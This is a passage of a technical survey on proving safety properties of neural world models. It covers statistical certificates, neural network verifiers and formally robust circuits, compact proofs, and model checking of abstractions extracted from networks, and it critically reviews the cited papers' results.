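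| What has to agree | Simple account | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| State of all 34 neurons | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| Final output | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

The simple account is clearly worse at predicting the internal state but better at reproducing the output, so anyone who looked only at outputs would choose it.

The reason seems to be that the final step depends only on whether any neurons are active, so an account can be wrong about which ones are and still give the right answer. If the lists in the simple account together cover all 32 assignments, that account is just a correct test of satisfiability. It would then disagree with the network only when the network makes a mistake, which happens 0.24% of the time, close to the measured limit of 0.29%. In that case, its excellent output score would show that the network is good at the task, but would show very little about how the network works.

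The output scores also depend on the choice of γ, which converts an abstract state back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, but their γ sets active neurons to 2. Without this boost, the limits on the output error rise from 0.0029 to 0.135 for the simple account and from 0.0128 to 0.249 for the decision trees.

The first block has the opposite problem, because its abstract state can be read accurately but may not determine the output. The state is the list of clauses, and α recovered it for every formula in the test set, ignoring order within clauses. But when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the block's activations with typical ones for the same list, the output changed for about 4% of formulas. Some of the typical activations are averages that the network may never produce, which could account for part of the 4%. If the rest is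 real, the same state can lead to different outputs, and a sound model would need two transitions out of some states.

The results also depend on how finely the states are divided. Palumbo and colleagues also examined a network that adds numbers modulo 113, whose intermediate values are continuous. When they treated two values as equal if they had the same effect on all later computation, the match was perfect on the test set. When they instead rounded one component's values to one decimal place, the upper bound on the error was 1, the worst possible. Merging states with the same later effects is reasonable only if those effects include everything the safety property mentions.

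For a world model, the score to certify is agreement on the next abstract state, because the property has to hold at every step and the network builds each prediction on the previous one. A confidence sequence works as well for this score as for outputs, and the engineer can run one for each abstract state and action. She would still only have a limit on the error rate. Even the perfect match on the clause lists gives a limit of 0.0000374, so the network could still misread about one formula in 27,000.

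## Proofs that hold over whole regions of input

Unlike a statistical certificate, a proof over a region rules out failures at every point in that region, including points nobody would think to test. The tools for such proofs come from neural network verification, which has mostly studied whether small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. Researchers have recently begun to use these tools to check claims about how a network works inside.

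### How a verifier covers a region

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It finds an input in the region that produces a forbidden output, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The first two terms cancel, so y always equals x. To prove that y stays below 1.5, a verifier could bound each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, because they allow the two copies of ReLU(x) to take different values.

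A better verifier treats negative and positive x as separate cases. If x is negative, both ReLU terms are 0 and y = x. If x is positive, both terms equal x, and y = x − x + x = x. In both cases y is at most 1, which completes the proof.

Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so 24 units can produce about 17 million. Leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN reduce the work by enclosing each unit's output between straight lines and splitting into cases only where the resulting bounds are too loose.

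### Circuits that agree with the network throughout a region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to prove claims about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to produce some behaviour by itself. To run it alone, researchers have to assign values to the other components, which they call patching. The simplest choice is to set every value to 0.

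Let N(z) be the network's output on an input z, and C(z, α) the circuit's output when the other components have the values α. A circuit is input-robust around an image x if

|C(z, α) − N(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x

"Within ε" means that no pixel value changes by more than ε, and δ is the difference in output that the researcher will tolerate.

A verifier normally checks one network, but this condition compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join a copy of the circuit and the full network into one larger network, in which both parts receive the same z. The forbidden outputs are those where the two results differ by more than δ. If the verifier proves that none can occur, the circuit is input-robust.

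The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each one if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit is still robust. The sampling-based method, used for comparison, runs the same search but checks only that the circuit and the network agree on the original images.

They tested both methods on image networks of the kind used in verification competitions. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of small photographs and GTSRB of German traffic signs. The TaxiNet network estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway. Each circuit had to work for a batch of three images. GTSRB had 129 batches, and the other datasets had 100 each.

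| Dataset | Components in the network | Size of sampled circuit | Size of proved circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

The paper gives 31 components for MNIST, but its layer sizes add up to 34. The sizes and times are averages. The sampling-based method took less than a second per circuit. The proved circuits were robust in every batch because the search never removes a component without a proof. Their size is the more interesting result, since they are only slightly larger than the circuits found by sampling.

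The sampling-based method is a weak baseline because it uses only three images and no altered versions of them. Also testing thousands of altered images would probably reveal more of the failures, though not necessarily all of them, since the worst changes to an image can be very rare. The percentages also depend on the criterion for agreement. In the main experiment on the three classifiers, only the score of the correct class had to stay within δ, so a "robust" circuit could still choose a different class from the network. When circuits on MNIST instead had to keep at least half of the original network's lead for the winning class over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

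The most important results for model checking come from enlarging the input region. On MNIST, when ε was raised from the main experiment's 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the proved circuits contained an average of 28.8 of the 34 components. On TaxiNet, doubling ε from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average to 7.9 of 8 filters. The proofs still work over these larger regions, but the proved circuits contain almost the whole network, so they simplify it very little.

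### Patching with a range of values

Setting the other components to 0 is rather arbitrary, because the network may never produce such values. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second condition. Let α(z) be the values that the components outside the circuit take when the network runs on z. A circuit is patching-robust around x if

|C(x, α(z)) − N(x)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x

Here the circuit always runs on the original image x, while the rest of the network takes its values from a nearby image z. This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the proof covers every source image in the region. The verifier again receives the network and the circuit joined together, but they now have separate inputs. The network passes its values for the missing components to the circuit.

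Hadad and colleagues compared circuits proved in this way with circuits found by patching with zeros or with average values.

| Dataset | Robust circuits, zeros | Robust circuits, averages | Size, zeros | Size, averages | Size, proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 715 s |
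| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 176 s |

Again, all of the proved circuits were robust. The figures for zeros and averages leave out batches where the verifier ran out of time. This happened in 31% of cases on CIFAR-10, so those two figures are the least reliable. The CIFAR-10 circuits contain about 65 of the 72 filters, so they explain little about the network. On MNIST, the proved circuits are smaller than the others, probably because values from a nearby image disturb the network less than zeros do.

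Patching robustness is close to a property the engineer needs. Her state map uses only a few directions in the activations. If she could prove that replacing the activations' components in all other directions has no effect on the next abstract state, that state would depend only on the present one, as the one-step equation requires. The discs experiment suggests that this property would often fail for the first variables she tries, since only 2–3% of an edit's effect stayed within the edited directions after one step.

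### Compact proofs

An earlier line of work uses an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and is right about 99.9% of the time. The aim is to prove a lower bound on accuracy:

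accuracy of N ≥ b

The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the program's answer is never higher than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, but this method would be impossible for a network with many more possible inputs. Shorter proofs draw on a study of how the networks work. A typical network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the numbers it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest.

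The first shorter proof uses only part of this explanation. The attention head outputs a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. If the network is correct on inputs such as (5, 60, 5, 30) and (12, 60, 12, 30), it must also be correct on (5, 60, 12, 30), which mixes them. The program therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Other proofs are even shorter because they use the fact that small numbers get little attention. The program makes one worst-case assumption about all the small numbers together instead of checking each one.

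| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Worst case over small numbers | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up contributions | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third needs only 16 times less work than the second and loses another 25 points. The last row shows how much the result depends on the details of the proof. Suppose two parts of the network contribute +y and −y to a score, where y is an input number between 0 and 63. The total is always 0, but bounding the parts separately gives a minimum of 0 − 63 = −63, as if y could be 0 and 63 at once. Gross and colleagues avoid some of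 this looseness by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimum.

Their most discouraging finding is that small errors left out of the explanation can make the bound on accuracy worthless. The pattern that makes the network attend to larger numbers is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, so the others seem safe to ignore, but it comes from multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

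A hundred independent errors of plus or minus 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it shows why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior. Such estimates would be useful for judging explanations, but they would not give an engineer a sound bound.

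A proved accuracy of 95.3% is still an average over inputs, which is not enough for safety. But these proofs cover the inputs case by case, and any case not shown to be right counts as wrong. The engineer could therefore also use them to identify which inputs are covered. She could treat the rest as unknown, as she would the inputs left over when she combines several small models.

Later work has extended the method to somewhat harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. Its explanation gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations of the same networks. Gross and colleagues had used transformers without the feedforward layers that most transformers contain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains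 a feedforward layer in a network that does modular addition, and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations, because a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. People have to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck for larger models. That paper proposes obtaining them from a sparse crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses the same features across several layers. It is still unclear whether this will work for large networks.

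### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study problems such as finding a circuit, with no more than a given number of neurons, that gives the same output as a feedforward network on one input. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and many problems of this kind are also hard to solve approximately.

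Adolfi and colleagues do find easier problems. They call a circuit quasi-minimal if it contains at least one known component whose removal would break it. In a network of 72 components, a binary search can find such a circuit with about seven checks, but the circuit may contain many unnecessary components. Trying to remove each component once takes 72 checks and usually gives a smaller circuit.

Even that search can get stuck. Hadad and colleagues give the example of the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. Removing either ReLU unit alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged. They prove that the search cannot get stuck like this if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Proving both kinds of robustness together guarantees this, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that any mixture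 of activations from different inputs could also occur in a single run. Most networks probably fail the last condition. The cart network that stores the gap in two units fails it because the units are equal on every picture.

None of this should worry the engineer much, because a circuit with unnecessary components is still correct, and so is an abstraction with more states than it needs. Her greater problem is that even a single check can be hard. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies when one input to a system can be removed without changing any of its decisions. He proves that checking one removal is coNP-complete for systems described by logical circuits, even with only two possible actions. Roughly, one counterexample can quickly show that the removal is unsafe, but probably no fast general method can prove that it is safe.

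Simas also gives an example of how misleading test results can be. A digit classifier reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to reproduce all of its predictions on 510 test inputs, but 15 are necessary to reproduce them on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. He could establish this without trying every input because the classifier is a decision tree, which divides the inputs into boxes with one prediction each, so he only had to compare boxes.

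His condition for a safe removal also applies to abstract states. The remaining inputs must never be the same in two situations that require different decisions. Similarly, the one-step equation requires that two vectors with the same abstract state lead to the same next abstract state. A neural network has no convenient boxes, so the engineer needs a verifier to check this condition.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

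Verification is NP-hard even for simple ReLU networks, but according to Hadad and colleagues, the best tools can handle some networks with millions of parameters and routinely prove robustness for moderately large image networks. Transformers, complex architectures and properties that involve time remain major challenges. The networks in their experiments are much smaller. The largest has about 270,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, and the MNIST network has 10,479. A transformer world model such as IRIS is therefore a poor candidate for verification at present.

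A verifier is also a complicated program that may have bugs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, want it to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Because such proofs can become enormous, they propose to prove the property for a smaller network first, in two parts:

1. If the smaller network has no forbidden output, neither does the original.
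2. The smaller network has no forbidden output.

To make the smaller network, the program removes neurons that behave similarly in the region and replaces their effect with an interval. Suppose two neurons both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer adds twice the first and subtracts the second. Their combined contribution is between 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. The smaller network uses this whole interval, so its possible outputs include every output the original can produce in the region. If the result is too loose, the program restores some detail and tries again.

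This is a sound abstraction in the sense that model checking requires, though it merges neurons within one run of the network rather than states. Elboher and colleagues describe it as work in progress and have not yet evaluated it. Their way of dividing the proof would suit the engineer, because she could check the transitions of her small model separately from the safety property.

### The query for an abstract transition

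The proofs by Hadad and colleagues and by Gross and colleagues concern a single run of a network that answers and stops. The former cover small regions around chosen images, and the latter cover all inputs to a toy task. Neither proves anything about how one abstract state leads to another. For that, the engineer would list the successors T(s, a) that she expects for a state s and an action a, and ask the verifier to find an activation vector x in R such that

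τ(x) = s and τ(f(x, a)) ∉ T(s, a)

R is a region that contains every vector the network can reach. If the verifier proves that no such x exists, she can leave out every arrow from s to a state outside the list. If it finds one, she adds the missing arrow or splits the state, and runs the verifier again. If it runs out of time, she adds arrows from s to all the states she has not ruled out. The small model is sound in all three cases, and no errors accumulate over the steps because the proof covers every x in R.

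This query would have exposed the fault in the cart network with two copies of the gap. The engineer expects that a move from gap 2 always leads to gap 1. The state map reads only u, so the verifier may choose any v. With u = 2 and v = 1, it finds that the next gap is 0, a collision. But it might instead choose v = 3, which leaves the gap at 2. The network never reaches that vector from a picture of the cart, so an arrow from 2 to 2 would be unnecessary. To exclude it, she needs a smaller R, along with a proof that the network starts in R and never leaves it:

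f(x, a) ∈ R for every x in R and every action a

Her query is easier than those of Hadad and colleagues in one respect, because it needs only one copy of the network. A linear τ adds little work, since "distance is small" could then mean that a weighted sum of the activations is below some threshold, which a verifier can handle directly. If τ were a more flexible map, the verifier would have to analyse another neural network before and after each step.

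The number of queries is manageable if there are few variables. For each state and action, the engineer can ask separately whether each variable could be true next and whether it could be false. With five variables and two actions, this takes 640 queries. At the 45-second limit that Hadad and colleagues set for most of their queries, they would take at most eight hours. With twenty variables, there would be 84 million queries, which could take one computer 120 years or a thousand computers about six weeks. The engineer could skip states that the model checker never reaches. Treating the variables separately may add unnecessary arrows, but it can't omit a necessary one.

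For a network with random steps, such as DreamerV3, she would ask for the lowest and highest probability of moving to each successor from anywhere in s. These bounds would give her an interval Markov decision process whose limits hold for every x, but they would be harder for the verifier to compute.

The size of the regions is the main obstacle. In the MNIST experiment, ε = 0.01, so each pixel can vary over a range of 0.02. Suppose a world model carries 32 numbers from step to step, each between −1 and 1. An abstract state restricts only a few directions, so in the others the numbers can vary over a range of up to 2, a hundred times wider. The verifier's bounds would then probably be so loose that most queries would run out of time, and the engineer would have to draw nearly all the arrows. Cutting each range in half would give 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, smaller regions to check, and each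 range would still be fifty times wider than in the MNIST experiment.

She has a better chance if she designs the world model to make the proof easier. It would be a small ReLU network that carries only a few numbers from step to step, most of them assigned to abstract variables from the start. Such a network might predict less accurately, but a verifier could probably answer her queries about it.

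## Model checking of models extracted from networks

Most engineers will not be able to design their world model around a verifier. Several research groups have still applied model checking to trained networks, by choosing states that do not require bounds over whole regions of activations. These states are the text a network has written so far, codes that another network learns, or the memory of a small controller that imitates the original. Some of these methods give sound results, while others give only averages. None of the studies below tested its states by overwriting activations inside a network.

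### Token prefixes as states

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) checks networks that generate their output one token at a time, as language models do. Its main example is a four-layer version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The model takes a description of a machine part and generates a manufacturing plan, a sequence of operations such as milling, drilling and grinding.

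Each state is the sequence of tokens written so far. The transition probabilities are those the network assigns to each possible next token. Each new token makes the sequence longer, so no run returns to an earlier state. The PRISM model checker can therefore compute exact probabilities in one pass, working back from the leaves of the tree to its root.

The full tree would be enormous. With 53 tokens and 20 steps, it has about 3 × 10^34 paths. The program therefore follows a token only if its probability is at least 0.5%, abandons any path whose total probability falls below 0.01%, and stops after 20 tokens. It sends all the probability that it does not follow to special end states, called sinks. If p is the checked probability that a finished plan has some property, and d is the probability in the sinks, then

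p ≤ true probability ≤ p + d

The lower limit holds because every path the program keeps is a real path with its real probability. The upper limit assumes that every diverted path would have had the property. Plans that break the output's grammar go to a separate sink, and d can leave out that sink because no later token can repair those plans. Spieker and colleagues call the result an under-approximation, since it keeps only some of the network's paths. A sound abstraction has to count every path in a sink as possibly harmful.

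They applied the method to eight versions of the network, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. This took 37,554 Markov chains, one for each combination of version and test part, and about 263,000 queries, none of which made PRISM fail. Five of the versions show the pattern:

| Share of data used for training | Plans correct in testing | Probability of a finished plan (lower limit) | Probability in the low-probability sink | Parts with at least 90% proved to go to correctly ordered plans |
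|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 12.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 100% |

The version trained on 15% of the data wrote the correct plan for every test part. It still put over 9% of its probability on completions that greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, never selects. A decoder that samples tokens at random would sometimes produce them, and test accuracy does not reflect this. The 9% is the probability of paths that the program did not follow, and it is not an error rate because some of those completions may be good plans. When Spieker and colleagues lowered the thresholds for the best version, on a sample of 200 parts, the share in the sink fell only from 2.5% to 1.9%. The network spreads the remaining 1.9% over a great many unlikely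 paths.

By convention, a plan starts with one operation that shapes the part, continues with any that refine it, and ends with any that finish its surface. In the versions trained on at least 10% of the data, no path that the program kept breaks this rule. Spieker and colleagues warn that this result does not prove the absence of violations, because the diverted paths may include some. The upper limit on violations is what matters for safety, and it averages 9.3% for the version trained on 15% of the data.

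The last column of the table needs similar care because, in the versions trained on at least 10% of the data, a part misses the 90% mark only because more than a tenth of its probability went into the sinks. The rise from 25% to 97% is therefore evidence that the network became more certain, not that it learned the rule.

A violation that the program finds is much stronger evidence than a result of zero. The program can also extract the most likely bad path for an engineer to read. For one part, the version trained on 1% of the data can generate a plan that starts with five-axis grinding, a finishing operation. This plan has a probability of 0.35%, and greedy decoding would never produce it.

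The program can narrow the limits by reopening the diverted branches that carry the most probability. On samples of 50 parts, five rounds of this reduced the median share in the sink from 9.0% to 6.7% for the version trained on 15% of the data, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the version trained on 1%.

A second case study used a network with 87 million parameters that generates molecules in a text notation called SMILES. RDKit, a chemistry program, checked whether each finished string describes a possible molecule. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about eight minutes to extract. For the 90 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, an average of 24.8% of the probability reached a finished string and 8.4% reached a valid one.

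Spieker and colleagues conclude that the network reliably assigns confidence to chemically meaningless strings, since about two-thirds of the probability on finished strings belongs to invalid molecules. That conclusion seems too strong, because three-quarters of the total probability is in the sinks. The true average chance of a valid molecule for these prompts could be anything from 8% to about 84%.

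Token prefixes work better as states for short outputs than for long simulations. IRIS, the Atari world model, turns each image into 16 tokens, so a limit of 20 tokens would end the search four tokens into the second predicted image. The probability diverted to the sinks also accumulates. If they collected 2.6% of the remaining probability for each image, as they do for each plan from the best version of the planning network, they would hold about 93% after 100 images. And because every history is a separate state, the tree never merges two histories that leave the ball in the same place.

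### Codes learned by an auto-encoder

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn the states with a neural network. They start with a simulated environment, whose equations they do not use, and a policy that already performs well in it. They then train an auto-encoder, which compresses each state of the environment into a short string of bits and approximately reconstructs the state from it. Training also produces transition probabilities between these codes and a new policy that selects actions from the code alone. Codes of 9 to 16 bits give 512 to 65,536 abstract states, which a model checker can search.

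The codes summarise the environment's state, not a network's activations. An engineer could probably apply the same method to a world model by treating the network as the environment and its latent vector as the state.

Some bits hold labels such as "unsafe", which the program copies from the true state instead of learning. This is sensible because a learned label could classify some collisions as safe. The other bits have no assigned meaning.

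The method measures its error with what Delgrange and colleagues call a local loss:

L = the average of D( true distribution of the next code, model's distribution of the next code )

For discrete codes, D is the share of probability that the model misplaces. The average covers the states and actions that come up when the new policy runs in the environment, which is why the loss is "local". It leads to a bound on the bisimulation distance between a state and its code. This distance is the largest difference between the two in any of a family of properties, including the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state. For properties based on labels, the bound is

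average distance ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, as in the simulation lemma.

Computing L exactly requires knowing the environment's probabilities, but an upper limit is easy to estimate. At each step of a run, the program records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the code that came next. The average of these values estimates the limit, and about 33,400 steps are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. The limit can be pessimistic. For example, if the next code depends on a fair coin, a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, and the estimate is still 0.5.

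The 2021 method tends to collapse during training, so that nearly every state receives the same code. On CartPole, only two codes remained in use until Delgrange and colleagues changed how they selected the training examples. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) describes a later version that avoids the collapse, includes the loss directly in the training objective and trains up to ten times faster.

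The later version also corrects a mistake that an engineer could easily make with her own abstract variables. Suppose a step leads to the goal half the time and to an unsafe state otherwise. A model that predicts the bits "goal" and "unsafe" independently gives each a probability of 0.5, so it assigns a probability of 0.25 to both being true and 0.25 to neither being true. The 2023 model predicts each bit given the earlier ones, so it can represent that exactly one is true. Treating variables separately can give wrong answers when the model includes probabilities, whereas it adds unnecessary arrows at worst when an engineer only draws arrows.

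The measured losses are high enough to make the bound useless. The table gives the 2023 results with γ = 0.99, and the last column applies the formula above to the measured losses:

| Task | Numbers in the environment's state | Codes | Upper limit on L | Bound on the average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 |
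| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 |

The distance for label-based properties cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 13 is uninformative. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the engineer would need a loss of about 0.001, 130 times smaller than the best in the table. The 2021 paper describes losses of 0.2 to 0.6 as upper limits on the distance, but in its formula for label-based properties, the limit is the loss multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99.

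The true distances may be much smaller than the bounds. Averaged over 30 runs, the new policies earned about as much reward in the environment as the originals, so the codes evidently keep most of what a policy needs. This makes the method promising but does not prove that its failure probabilities are right.

Those probabilities are also discounted. The model checker computed a failure value of 3.2% for CartPole. If every failure happened at step 100, the undiscounted probability would be 0.032/0.99^100, or about 8.7%. L is also an average, so it can be small even if the model is inaccurate in rare states. To compare two states that share a code, Delgrange and colleagues multiply the bound by the sum of their 1/ξ values, where ξ is how often the policy visits a state. If the policy visits one of them on only one step in a thousand, the bound grows at least a thousandfold.

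Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often static. These estimates depend on the assumption that the data always come from the same distribution, but an agent changes which states it visits as it learns. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and its four parts are rewards derived from formal specifications, verification throughout learning, error estimates that the agent updates as it collects data, and world models that a language model writes as programs for a model checker.

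Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that has learned a warehouse's main corridor and finds a shortcut it has hardly ever used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. He wants the verifier to mark the route as uncertified. That would help a great deal and seems easier than proving the shortcut safe, since the program mainly has to track where its data are sparse.

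The world models written as programs would have named variables, and such a program is close to the high-level model that an experimenter must write before searching a network for its variables. Delgrange does not suggest testing the programs through such a search.

### Extracting a controller and discarding the network

Researchers have extracted finite-state models from recurrent networks since the 1990s. Weiss and colleagues adapted L*, an algorithm for learning automata. It tests whether the network accepts particular strings, groups prefixes that appear to allow the same continuations, proposes an automaton, and searches for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. If it finds one, it revises the automaton. Finding none may only mean that the search was too short. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) convert a small recurrent network into a finite-state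 machine and then search for a short program that does the same thing.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do not need the extracted model to be faithful to the network, because they use it in the network's place. They train a recurrent network to act in an environment it can observe only partly, then extract a model that imitates it, in the form of a small controller. The controller has a few memory states, and its next action and next memory state depend only on the current memory state and observation. They combine the controller with an exact model of the environment into one Markov chain, and the Storm model checker computes the controller's performance. If the controller imitates the network badly, it may perform worse, but Storm's result for it is still correct.

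They extract controllers in two ways, both using only the network's recorded observations and actions. An existing algorithm called Alergia arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose later actions are statistically similar. Their own method trains a second network whose memory can be in only a fixed number of states, and extracts the controller from it.

Three memory states were often enough. In the "evade" problem, which has 314,000 environment states, the network succeeded in about 85% of simulated runs, and the three-state controller had a verified success probability of 84%. A leading solver that works directly from the environment's model produced a controller with a success probability of 58%. The solver did clearly better on one of the seven problems.

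Extraction reduced performance more when a single controller had to work for thousands of variants of an environment. In one such problem, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network use continuous memory, it matched the original, so the limit on memory states caused the gap.

This approach works because an engineer can choose her controller, but not how the world behaves. If she replaced a neural world model with a small extracted one, her proofs would hold exactly for the small model, but she would still need to know whether it describes the world. The method is therefore most useful to someone who already trusts a model of the environment and wants a controller she can verify.

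### Certifying single transitions from behaviour

A world model may be accurate in some places and poor in others, so it makes sense to certify it one transition at a time. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that pursue stated goals, using only the agents' choices.

Suppose an agent on an icy track has an action that works 72% of the time, and it will try the action nine times. We offer it a choice between two goals, exactly six successes or exactly seven, and its first action commits it to one of them. An agent that knows the odds should choose seven, which is the better choice only if the action works at least 70% of the time. We then offer it seven or eight. It should again choose seven, which is the better choice only if the action works at most 80% of the time. The two choices imply a probability between 70% and 80%, and the method uses the midpoint,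 75%, as its estimate.

With n tries, the estimate can differ from the true probability P by at most

( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ) / (1 − 2δ)

where δ allows for imperfect choices. An agent meets the condition if its chance of achieving each test goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With 100 tries, a δ of 0.01 and a P of 0.5, the error is less than 0.8 percentage points.

A serious limitation of the procedure is that it needs the true probability to issue the certificate. It computes a range from the agent's choices and certifies the transition only if the true probability lies in that range. Lu and colleagues point out that a simulator or recorded data can often supply this value, but an engineer who has it can put it into her small model without querying the agent. The certificate is more useful for auditing, because it shows whether an agent she can't look inside behaves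 as if it knows the probabilities at a critical step.

The same problem weakens the evidence from their experiments. In a grid world with 20 states, the certified estimates had much smaller errors than the uncertified ones, but the filter had already removed estimates whose implied range missed the true value. In a maze with 625 states, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door placed on certified transitions, but often went round in circles when the task involved a pen and paper placed on uncertified transitions. The maze experiment is a better test of whether certificates predict success, though it compares only two tasks.

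Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect world model in which the same behaviour would count as good. Someone who sees only the agent's choices may therefore mistake a wrong model for the right one.

### What interventions could add

To argue about the codes in an auto-encoded model, people need names for them. An engineer could apply the method to a world model's latent vector and then look for the meaning of each bit. To test whether the fifth bit means "the pole leans left", she would find the activations that determine it, swap them between two runs, and check whether the world model then predicts a fall to the other side. Some bits may well have no simple meaning, in which case she should probably choose named variables first and train the encoder to use them.

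Swaps could also show that a code depends on the wrong activations. In the cart network with an inert copy of the gap, an encoder that reads the copy would have the same local loss as one that reads the unit the network uses, but overwriting the copy would distinguish the two.

Once a latent model is finite, a researcher can test its bits exhaustively. CartPole's latent model has 512 nine-bit codes and two actions, so testing every bit flip takes only 4,608 comparisons. If flipping one bit never changes a label, the policy's choice or the probabilities of the other eight bits, the researcher can delete that bit and halve the number of states. The test would prove that the bit is unnecessary in the latent model, but it would not reduce the error between that model and the environment.

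Merging states would help most in the tree of token prefixes. To check the order of operations in a plan, we only need to know which stage the plan has reached (shaping, refining or finishing) or whether it has already broken the rule. Swapping activations between plans could show whether the network represents the stage, but two plans at the same stage may still have different next steps, because the network must also keep track of which operations it has listed. Merging them requires a range for each transition probability, as in any interval model, and interventions on a sample of plans would not give the bounds of that range.

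In the manufacturing example, she could find the range by having a computer examine every state the program keeps, because there are only 7,840 possible parts and the well-trained versions have about 16 states for each. But a model that small doesn't need merging. For a network that does, such as one that writes thousands of tokens, she would have to use a verifier or accept wide ranges.

Interventions would add very little to the proof for Hudák and colleagues' controllers. They might still help a person who has to approve the controller, by showing what the original network was tracking when the controller entered each memory state.

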